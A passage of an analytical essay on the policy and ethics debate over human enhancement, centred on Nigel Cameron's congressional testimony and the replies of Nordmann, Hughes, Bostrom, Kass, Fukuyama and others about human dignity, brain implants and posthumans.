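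The group made sixteen recommendations, including a permanent observatory to follow research as it happened, wider ethical review of publicly funded projects, an international code of good conduct, and "a strict line" between military ambitions and European development. These recommendations are far more specific than anything in Cameron's testimony, but most of them concern how to run research. The experts were enthusiastic about the research itself, and their sample projects were machine translation, the treatment of obesity, and buildings that generate their own energy.

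Cameron and the experts agree about implants for different reasons. He thinks human nature is at stake, while they mostly doubt that implants would work well and would rather spend the money on health, education and energy. Cameron tells Congress that the experts' major concern was cognitive science, but they also urged European governments to "expand and deepen" their commitment to it. They also admit that engineering for the mind changes minds too, since even video games do. The cognitive scientist Andy Clark has taken this objection further, arguing that if people absorb their tools into the way they think, a device someone consults all day may change her as much as one inside her skull.

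CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, from a later EU research project, says that people came to see the group's concept as the official European approach. The concept had little influence elsewhere. Fuller found that scholars usually cited the European work only as a critique of the American report.

### Should policy assume that the forecasts are right?

Cameron told the subcommittee that policymakers would be "prudent to assume" that leading researchers may achieve what they expect to. Most of his testimony depends on this assumption. He claims only that clever people think something like a super-race is possible, not that one is coming.

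Nordmann, whose report Cameron had just recommended, had objected to this way of reasoning a year earlier in *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007). He describes a trick in which a writer starts with a technology that might be possible, moves to a consequence that demands attention now, and drops the "if". For example, if science could abolish ageing, then withholding the cure might be like murder. Once the "if" is dropped, anyone who doubts the research is accused of complicity in murder. Nordmann blames critics of enhancement as much as its promoters, because denouncing a far-fetched future helps make it believable.

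He has two further complaints. Ethical attention is scarce, and people who give it to immortality have less for the technologies already changing their lives. We also have no sound basis for judging what the future will bring, since our own standards may not survive into it. He wants us to ask instead why we should accept a particular promise today. *From Nano to Quantum*, a later paper on the ethics of new technologies, treats this as a major line of argument in the debate over nanotechnology, and says that Nordmann and Arie Rip later called for a "reality check" before any ethical discussion begins.

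Cameron's use of a cancer forecast illustrates Nordmann's point. The US National Cancer Institute had said that by 2015 cancer would be at worst a chronic condition. Around the end of 2006, in *Nano Technology*, Cameron called this claim "extraordinary by any account" and cited the Nobel laureate Paul Nurse, who expected it to fail and to damage public trust in science. In his 2008 testimony, Cameron discussed the same forecast as a matter of equity, saying that the cure would probably not reach patients in the poorest countries, without repeating his doubt about whether there would be a cure.

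Nurse was right about the forecast. Cancer killed nearly 600,000 Americans in 2015 and has killed about 600,000 a year since, although the age-adjusted death rate has kept falling.

Cameron's prediction that brain implants would start as medicine and spread to healthy buyers has held up better, but only the first half has come true so far. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, gave its first implant to a paralysed man in January 2024 and had about a dozen users by the autumn of 2025, all of them severely paralysed. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, describe medical use as common but still discuss enhancement as a prospect.

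The spread to healthy buyers had not begun by then, and older devices give little reason to think it would happen automatically. Surgeons have fitted cochlear implants since the 1970s without creating a market among people who hear well. Brain surgery has to offer a healthy person a great deal before it is worth the risk. The European experts wrote a short piece of science fiction in which brain implants go on sale and fail because a voice-controlled wristband already does the same job.

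Nordmann's scepticism has its own poor results, though. He quotes workshop minutes that recorded how fast patients could spell through a brain interface: 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, a few years later. If progress continued at that rate, the minutes suggested, these devices might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought there was no such trend to extend. The date was too early, but in 2023 two Californian teams reported that paralysed patients had produced 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. (These systems decode a patient's attempt to speak, so Nordmann can still say that nobody is reading thoughts.)

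Another of his examples, a criticism of Nick Bostrom, has aged worse. Bostrom had argued that people should consider what human-level AI would mean, because nobody could be sure it wouldn't arrive by 2050. Cameron later reasoned about AI in almost the same way. AI has since advanced much faster than most sceptics of 2007 expected, and a few more years of thought about it would have been worthwhile.

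So Cameron's premise is acceptable if "prudent to assume" means "worth some preparation". It can be sensible to prepare for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. But the premise gives policymakers no way to judge which forecasts deserve the effort, and it applied equally to the end of cancer deaths and the arrival of brain interfaces. It is probably enough to justify the assessment that Cameron actually requested, which costs little, but it would be a poor basis for banning anything.

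### Allies on the left

Cameron wanted cooperation across the abortion divide, and his Institute on Biotechnology and the Human Future put this into practice by bringing evangelicals together with feminists and environmentalists. Tennant lists among its leading voices the legal scholar Lori Andrews and Judy Norsigian, a co-author of the feminist health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*. Mitchell, another member, said the institute also included people from the Sierra Club and Greenpeace, and called the coalition "odd but hopeful". He said the feminists feared that big business would use the new technologies to exploit women.

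In 2010 Cameron and Wyatt warned religious conservatives that treating abortion as the model for every question about biotechnology made such alliances harder. Conservatives who do this, they wrote, "unwittingly marginalise their position" and help the scientists and companies that want no limits.

What happened to the manifesto's demands suggests that they were right. The law against genetic discrimination, which didn't require anyone to take a view on embryos, passed almost unanimously, while the cloning ban stalled over that question. Cameron was partly responsible for this, since his own council's manifesto condemned research cloning as killing and left no room for a narrower ban on cloned babies.

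The alliance would probably have been weaker on enhancement. Feminists and evangelicals could agree that companies should not own embryos or pay women to take risks with their health. But someone who defends abortion because a woman should control her own body would need a special reason to support a law that stops an adult from choosing a brain implant for herself, and Cameron gives none in his testimony.

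## How did transhumanists answer Cameron and other conservative critics?

Many transhumanists believe adults have a right to alter their own bodies, and in 2006 they invited Cameron to argue with them about it. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, held a conference on enhancement and human rights at Stanford Law School from 26 to 28 May. James Hughes, the institute's director, chaired it. In the announcement, *IEET Enhancement Conf*, Hughes (2006) admitted that enhancement carried real risks, but reported its defenders' view that bans on consensual use would threaten human rights more.

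### Cameron at Stanford

Stanford officials tried to stop the event when they heard about its theme. George Dvorsky, a Canadian transhumanist who spoke there, wrote for the IEET that the law professor Henry Greely persuaded them to let it go ahead.

The only known record of Cameron's talk is a few lines in Andy Miah's rough notes from the audience, *Stanford Law School Ron Bailey, Reason Magazine* (2009). Cameron granted that the line between therapy and enhancement is hard to draw, and said nobody claims otherwise. He thought it naive to appeal to the freedom of science, since social norms already constrain research. He saw the enhancement debate as really an argument about what a good life is, and expected that argument to dominate the century. When someone pointed out that humans have always enhanced their muscles, Cameron answered that steroids concerned him much less.

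At least in Miah's version, the talk contains no argument that enhancement is wrong. Cameron defended society's right to set limits, but Hughes's announcement had already rejected "total laissez-faire".

The second "human" in Cameron's joke about the programme was presumably William Hurlbut, a Stanford physician who sat on President Bush's bioethics council. Cameron left out at least one sceptic, Patrick Hopkins, who argued in Cameron's session that people who want enhancement for power or gratification would become less than human.

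Dvorsky praised Cameron and Hurlbut for challenging the case for enhancement directly instead of relying on "tired conservative and religious arguments". Miah's notes support this for Cameron but only partly for Hurlbut. A student asked Hurlbut about Nick Bostrom's "reversal test". Under this test, anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase a human capacity must either accept that reducing it would be good or explain why the present level is best. Hurlbut replied that human capacities are in balance, so improving one upsets the others, and then turned to St Francis, who became weak in order to become strong. The point about balance does answer the test, but it is a claim about biology and would fail for any enhancement that did not upset other capacities.

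According to Reason's *Human Rights and Human Enhancement*, by the science writer Ronald Bailey, Cameron had warned that unregulated biotechnology might produce thousands of Madonna clones, or children bred for sport. As a compromise, another speaker, the philosopher Fritz Allhoff, proposed allowing a change to inheritable genes only if every future generation would rationally consent to it. He suggested starting with what John Rawls called primary goods, such as health and intelligence, which any rational person wants whatever her plans in life. Changes for blue eyes or extra height would not qualify. Bailey preferred to wait and see whether the clones Cameron warned of appeared.

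Allhoff's test would let parents protect a child against malaria but not choose a placid child, and Lewis's argument leads to roughly the same conclusion. The test would also let parents choose a cleverer child, but the child's consent doesn't settle whether that is acceptable, because she may be glad of an advantage that comes at her classmates' expense.

### The "new feudalism"

Cameron and Wyatt expect the first healthy buyers of brain implants to be a small part of society. The implants would make these people cleverer and therefore richer, so they could afford better implants. They might eventually hold "power of all kinds", an outcome Cameron and Wyatt call a new feudalism.

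Whether it happens depends largely on how fast everyone else catches up. Suppose each new model raises its owner's earnings by a fifth and a new one comes out every five years. After four models, someone who bought them all earns about twice as much as someone who bought none. But if prices fall fast enough for everyone else to buy each model five years late, the gap stays at a fifth.

In January 2007 the religion website Beliefnet asked Dvorsky to respond to an interview in which Cameron had said that nanotechnology might diminish what it means to be human. No copy of that interview has been found, so we know Cameron's side only through Beliefnet's questions to Dvorsky. One question was about enhanced people with "supercomputing brains" lording it over those who could not afford chips. In Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology will reshape humanity* (2007), which reprinted the exchange, Dvorsky replied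 that the rich and powerful already lord it over the poor and that enhancement would not create the problem. He expected prices to fall, wanted universal healthcare to spread the technology, and thought that enhancement could even reduce injustice by making up for bad luck in the genetic lottery.

Inequality already exists, but Cameron worries that implants would compound it. The prediction that prices will fall is a better answer, though electronics get cheaper much faster than surgery does. Dvorsky's remedy also requires voters to pay for other people's implants. In *Beyond the human race and human racism*, Hughes similarly expects the future conflict to be over access, with unmodified people opposing whoever denies them the technology rather than posthumans as such. Neither Dvorsky nor Hughes shows that the people who want wider access will win.

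Dvorsky had less patience with the fear of becoming "less human". He thought common sense would deal with it, because people stop hammering nails into their hands once they notice that it hurts. But some harms don't hurt the person who causes them. For instance, a drug that made someone indifferent to her children might feel pleasant to her.

Beliefnet also asked whether suffering makes people more empathetic, a view it attributed to "some people" rather than to Cameron specifically. Dvorsky answered that young children and sociopaths lack empathy and that no amount of suffering would give it to them. Other people might still learn empathy from suffering, however. He is more convincing when he says that he finds nothing noble in keeping diseases and the ravages of ageing. Cameron would presumably agree about the diseases, since he wants doctors to heal the sick.

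Dvorsky feared that nanotechnology could bring new weapons and constant surveillance, and even thought that self-replicating machines might destroy the Earth's ecosystem. He called for a stronger United Nations and a global licensing agency, which is more than Cameron asked Congress for the following year.

### Kass, Fukuyama and Annas

Cameron's best-known allies on enhancement argue without relying on God. Leon Kass holds that every kind of creature has its own given nature and that ours is a gift that deserves respect. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes his claim that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanizing, and that turning him into more than a man "might be so as well". Kass expects complete mastery over human nature to leave people as contented as cows. Like Cameron, he refers readers to Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*.

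Kass calls human nature a gift but doesn't say who gave it. Cameron can explain why the human form deserves special respect, since he believes that God took it on, but Kass needs another reason. Bostrom answers Kass that cancer, malaria and dementia are also nature's gifts, as is our capacity for torture and genocide. This seems to refute the idea that we should respect whatever nature provides. Kass could say that we should respect only the good gifts, but then he would be relying on a standard of goodness rather than on the fact that nature gave them.

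Bostrom also answers the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose version of Lewis's argument was that designers would hold power over defenceless descendants. Bostrom replies that those descendants would have better technology than ours and could undo anything they disliked. This reply works for health or intelligence but less well for temperament, because a woman whose parents chose her to be docile may never want to undo that choice.

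Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights depend on something all humans share, which he calls "Factor X". He defines it as reason, language, emotion and other qualities combined in a human whole, rather than any one of them alone. If some people altered that whole, he thinks they would endanger the belief that everyone has the same basic worth. Cameron also wants equal worth for every human being, but he bases it on creation in God's image, so he doesn't need to identify a special human quality.

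Hughes finds Fukuyama's Factor X suspiciously convenient, because Fukuyama refuses to separate it into parts that someone could improve. He asks why raising the average height by six inches would break the bond between citizens, when people four feet tall and seven feet tall are already fellow citizens. Bostrom adds that Western societies gave full moral standing to women, non-white people and men without property without having to reduce anyone else's. This is good evidence that moral standing is not in fixed supply. But Bostrom sets aside foetuses and late-stage Alzheimer's patients as cases that people should perhaps decide separately, and both are among those Cameron is most anxious to protect.

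The bioethicist George Annas fears violence between posthumans and ordinary people. In 2002, he, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed treating cloning and inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity. They predicted that posthumans would probably regard ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might attack first. Cameron wanted the same two practices banned and warned Congress about a "super-race". Andrews was also a leading voice in his institute. Annas's argument needs no theology, but it depends wholly on the prediction of violence being sound.

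Bostrom thinks the argument that humans and posthumans would go to war is a poor one. He expects a continuum of variously modified people rather than two hostile species. He also points out that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already gang up on the shortest tenth, and that laws and institutions help to explain why they don't. But height is a bad comparison, because it gives people hardly any advantage in organising an army. European colonists had a large advantage in weapons and shipping, and many of them did enslave and slaughter people. His continuum argument is stronger, since it is hard to start a war between two sides when most people are somewhere in the middle.

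### Hughes on "human-racism"

The harshest reply, Hughes's "Beyond Human Nature" (2007), appeared in *Nanoscale*, a book that Cameron co-edited. Hughes argues that human nature is an illusion left over from belief in the soul, and that people who defend it against enhancement are "human-racists". His examples include Andrews and the manifesto that Cameron's council released in 2003.

Hughes first attacks the idea of human nature as vague. After thousands of years, he writes, people still can't agree whether it is good or wicked, or whether it includes things we share with other animals, such as mortality. No generation of hominids was the first to have it. Its defenders also can't say which modification would end it, and he teases Kass by asking whether a man may have tiny antennae but not big ones. Hughes also argues that people are born with impulses towards aggression and selfishness,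 so it may be our duty to change our nature.

Much of this does not apply to Cameron, whose view of dignity does not depend on a list of human traits. His ally C. Ben Mitchell told Tennant that the image of God is a status that humans hold, not shorthand for capacities such as reason or self-awareness. Hughes thinks it is awkward for his opponents that small children and people with dementia reason no better than some apes. Cameron and Mitchell can answer that these people have dignity simply because they belong to the human species.

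The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't make the concept useless either. Nobody can name the day a boy becomes a man, but boys and men are still different. If concepts needed sharp boundaries, Hughes would have to give up his own standard, self-awareness, which also develops gradually in every child.

But a law needs a definite line. The manifesto's signatories had one, since a laboratory either clones a human embryo or doesn't, and a court can decide which without a theory of human nature. Cameron had no such line when he told Congress that enhancement raised questions about the human condition, so Hughes's complaint is fair there. Mitchell also creates a problem for his own side. If human beings remain human "from conception through eternity", as he says, it is hard to see how an implant could make anyone less human.

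Hughes argues that defenders of human nature, like racists, tie people's standing to their biology, though they favor a larger group. He compares their calls to ban mixing human and animal DNA to old laws against interracial marriage.

But racists deny full standing to people who already exist. The manifesto's signatories declared that "every human being is possessed of an equal dignity", and named the aged, the sick and people with genetic diseases. They wanted to stop scientists from creating certain people, which is different from denying those people rights once they are born. Someone who opposes cloning can still believe that a cloned child has the same worth as any other child, and anyone who shares Cameron's view of dignity must believe it.

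Hughes's own standard may exclude more people, because he bases solidarity on recognising that another being has "self-awareness, feelings and thoughts like our own", which a newborn or a patient with very advanced dementia may not have. Wesley J. Smith, a conservative who reported on the Stanford conference in the Washington Examiner's *The Catman Cometh*, objected that Hughes's theory would grant citizenship to self-aware robots but deny it to some humans.

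The comparison is more persuasive where critics rely on disgust. Hughes quotes Yuval Levin, who worked for Kass's council and wrote that "our stomachs recoil" when people cross the boundaries between humans, beasts and gods. Many white Americans once felt the same disgust at interracial marriage, so disgust proves very little. It would also be wrong to deny rights to an intelligent, feeling posthuman merely because of its genes, and Cameron does not say in his articles on enhancement how people should treat one. But Hughes goes much too far when he calls people who bomb abortion clinics "soldiers in the human-racist effort", because the signatories asked for legislation.

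Hughes wants democracies to use laws, social norms and economic incentives to encourage reason and empathy and to discourage greed and hatred, rather than leave enhancement to a free market. Most people would like those results, but his proposal would let a majority shape what later people are like, which is the power that Lewis feared. Hughes doesn't explain what would stop a worse majority from choosing worse traits.

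### Two kinds of dignity

Bostrom's reply is more careful because he separates two meanings of "dignity". One is moral status, a right to a basic level of respect that nobody can take away. The other is excellence, or being worthy and noble, which people have to very different degrees. A murderer and a saint have equal moral status but differ in excellence. Bostrom argues that a posthuman could have both kinds of dignity.

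Given Bostrom's distinction, Cameron's claim that enhancement would "demean human dignity" could also mean that enhanced people would live less nobly. They might, but that would depend on the person and the implant. Bostrom would add that some people already live badly, and that society usually responds with education and persuasion, not prohibition.

Bostrom and Cameron disagree about where moral status comes from. Bostrom argues that dignity consists in "what we are and what we have the potential to become" and does not depend on pedigree. Cameron traces it to an act of God.

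A 2008 essay in The New Atlantis, first published in a volume from the President's Council on Bioethics, attacks Bostrom's position. The essayist argues that if dignity lies in overcoming our limits, transhumanists must despise people as they are now. Some transhumanists say that posthumans will be as far beyond us as we are beyond bacteria. The essayist replies that we could not understand such a future, so we would have no grounds for calling it progress. The essayist also argues that transhumanists, unlike believers in God or natural rights, have no basis for equality, so the enhanced would probably become an aristocracy that pitied everyone else.

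The charge of contempt is weak. The essayist supports it with Bostrom's list of nature's poisoned gifts, which includes malaria, but a person can hate a disease without despising the people who catch it. The point about progress applies to the most extreme forecasts, but not to an extra thirty years of good health, which anyone can understand.

The objection about equality is much stronger. Bostrom says that humans and posthumans can have the same moral status, but he doesn't explain why they should. If status depends on what a being is and could become, a posthuman might reasonably claim a higher status. Bostrom could say that every being above some threshold counts equally, but he would still have to defend the threshold.

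Even so, the essayist does not support a general ban. Speakers at Stanford had discussed Dennis Avner, known as Catman, who had tattooed his face and sharpened his teeth to look like a cat. The essayist would tolerate Avner but pity him. Cameron's theology leads to much the same attitude towards someone who chooses to become a cyborg.

### Hughes turns the argument on machines

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Posthuman Dignity and the Rights of Artificial Minds* (2015), Bostrom gave the closing lecture at Stanford on that subject. Smith reported that Bostrom said discriminating against a mind because it runs on silicon would be as odious as racism. Twenty years later, Hughes is much warier of such minds.

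In his October 2026 essay, Hughes returns to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose 2010 book *Humanity's End* criticised Hughes, Bostrom and two other transhumanists. Agar argued that our values depend on the kind of beings we are, so we have no reason to want to become something radically different. He also thought radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from ours. Even if they were kind, we would live under a power we could not understand.

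Hughes now thinks this is a strong argument against artificial superintelligence and a weak one against enhancing people. His example is a woman who gets a brain implant for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing. She is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes and grieves. Enhanced people like her would arrive one at a time, through medical systems that a democracy can regulate. He writes that superintelligent machines are arriving all at once and are opaque even to their makers. He therefore wants a "conservative immigration policy" under which machines might earn legal rights gradually, as they gain our trust.

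In *How going to space changes the debate about radical human enhancement*, Agar (2025) retracts part of his case against radical enhancement. He accepts that people who settle in space may need it, although it may still be imprudent and immoral for people who stay on Earth.

Hughes's example is persuasive about the woman he describes, but she is not radically enhanced. A long series of small changes could still produce someone her neighbours could not understand. Hughes himself wants to admit only beings with "mutually intelligible moral codes", so a society might have to be as cautious about her distant successors as about machines.

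He has also moved a little closer to Fukuyama. He says we should welcome human migrants because they belong to our species and share our needs and fears. In 2007 he might have called that human-racism. He can fairly reply that he treats species as evidence of how people will behave, not as the source of their worth. But he is admitting that a shared nature makes it easier for people to trust each other, which is a good part of what Fukuyama feared losing.

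Hughes adds that billionaires are already the dangerous posthumans, because their money gives them political power, mass surveillance and control over information. This supports Cameron's argument more than Hughes seems to notice. Billionaires could afford the first brain implants, and if they already have that much influence over governments, it is harder to trust those governments to share the implants fairly.
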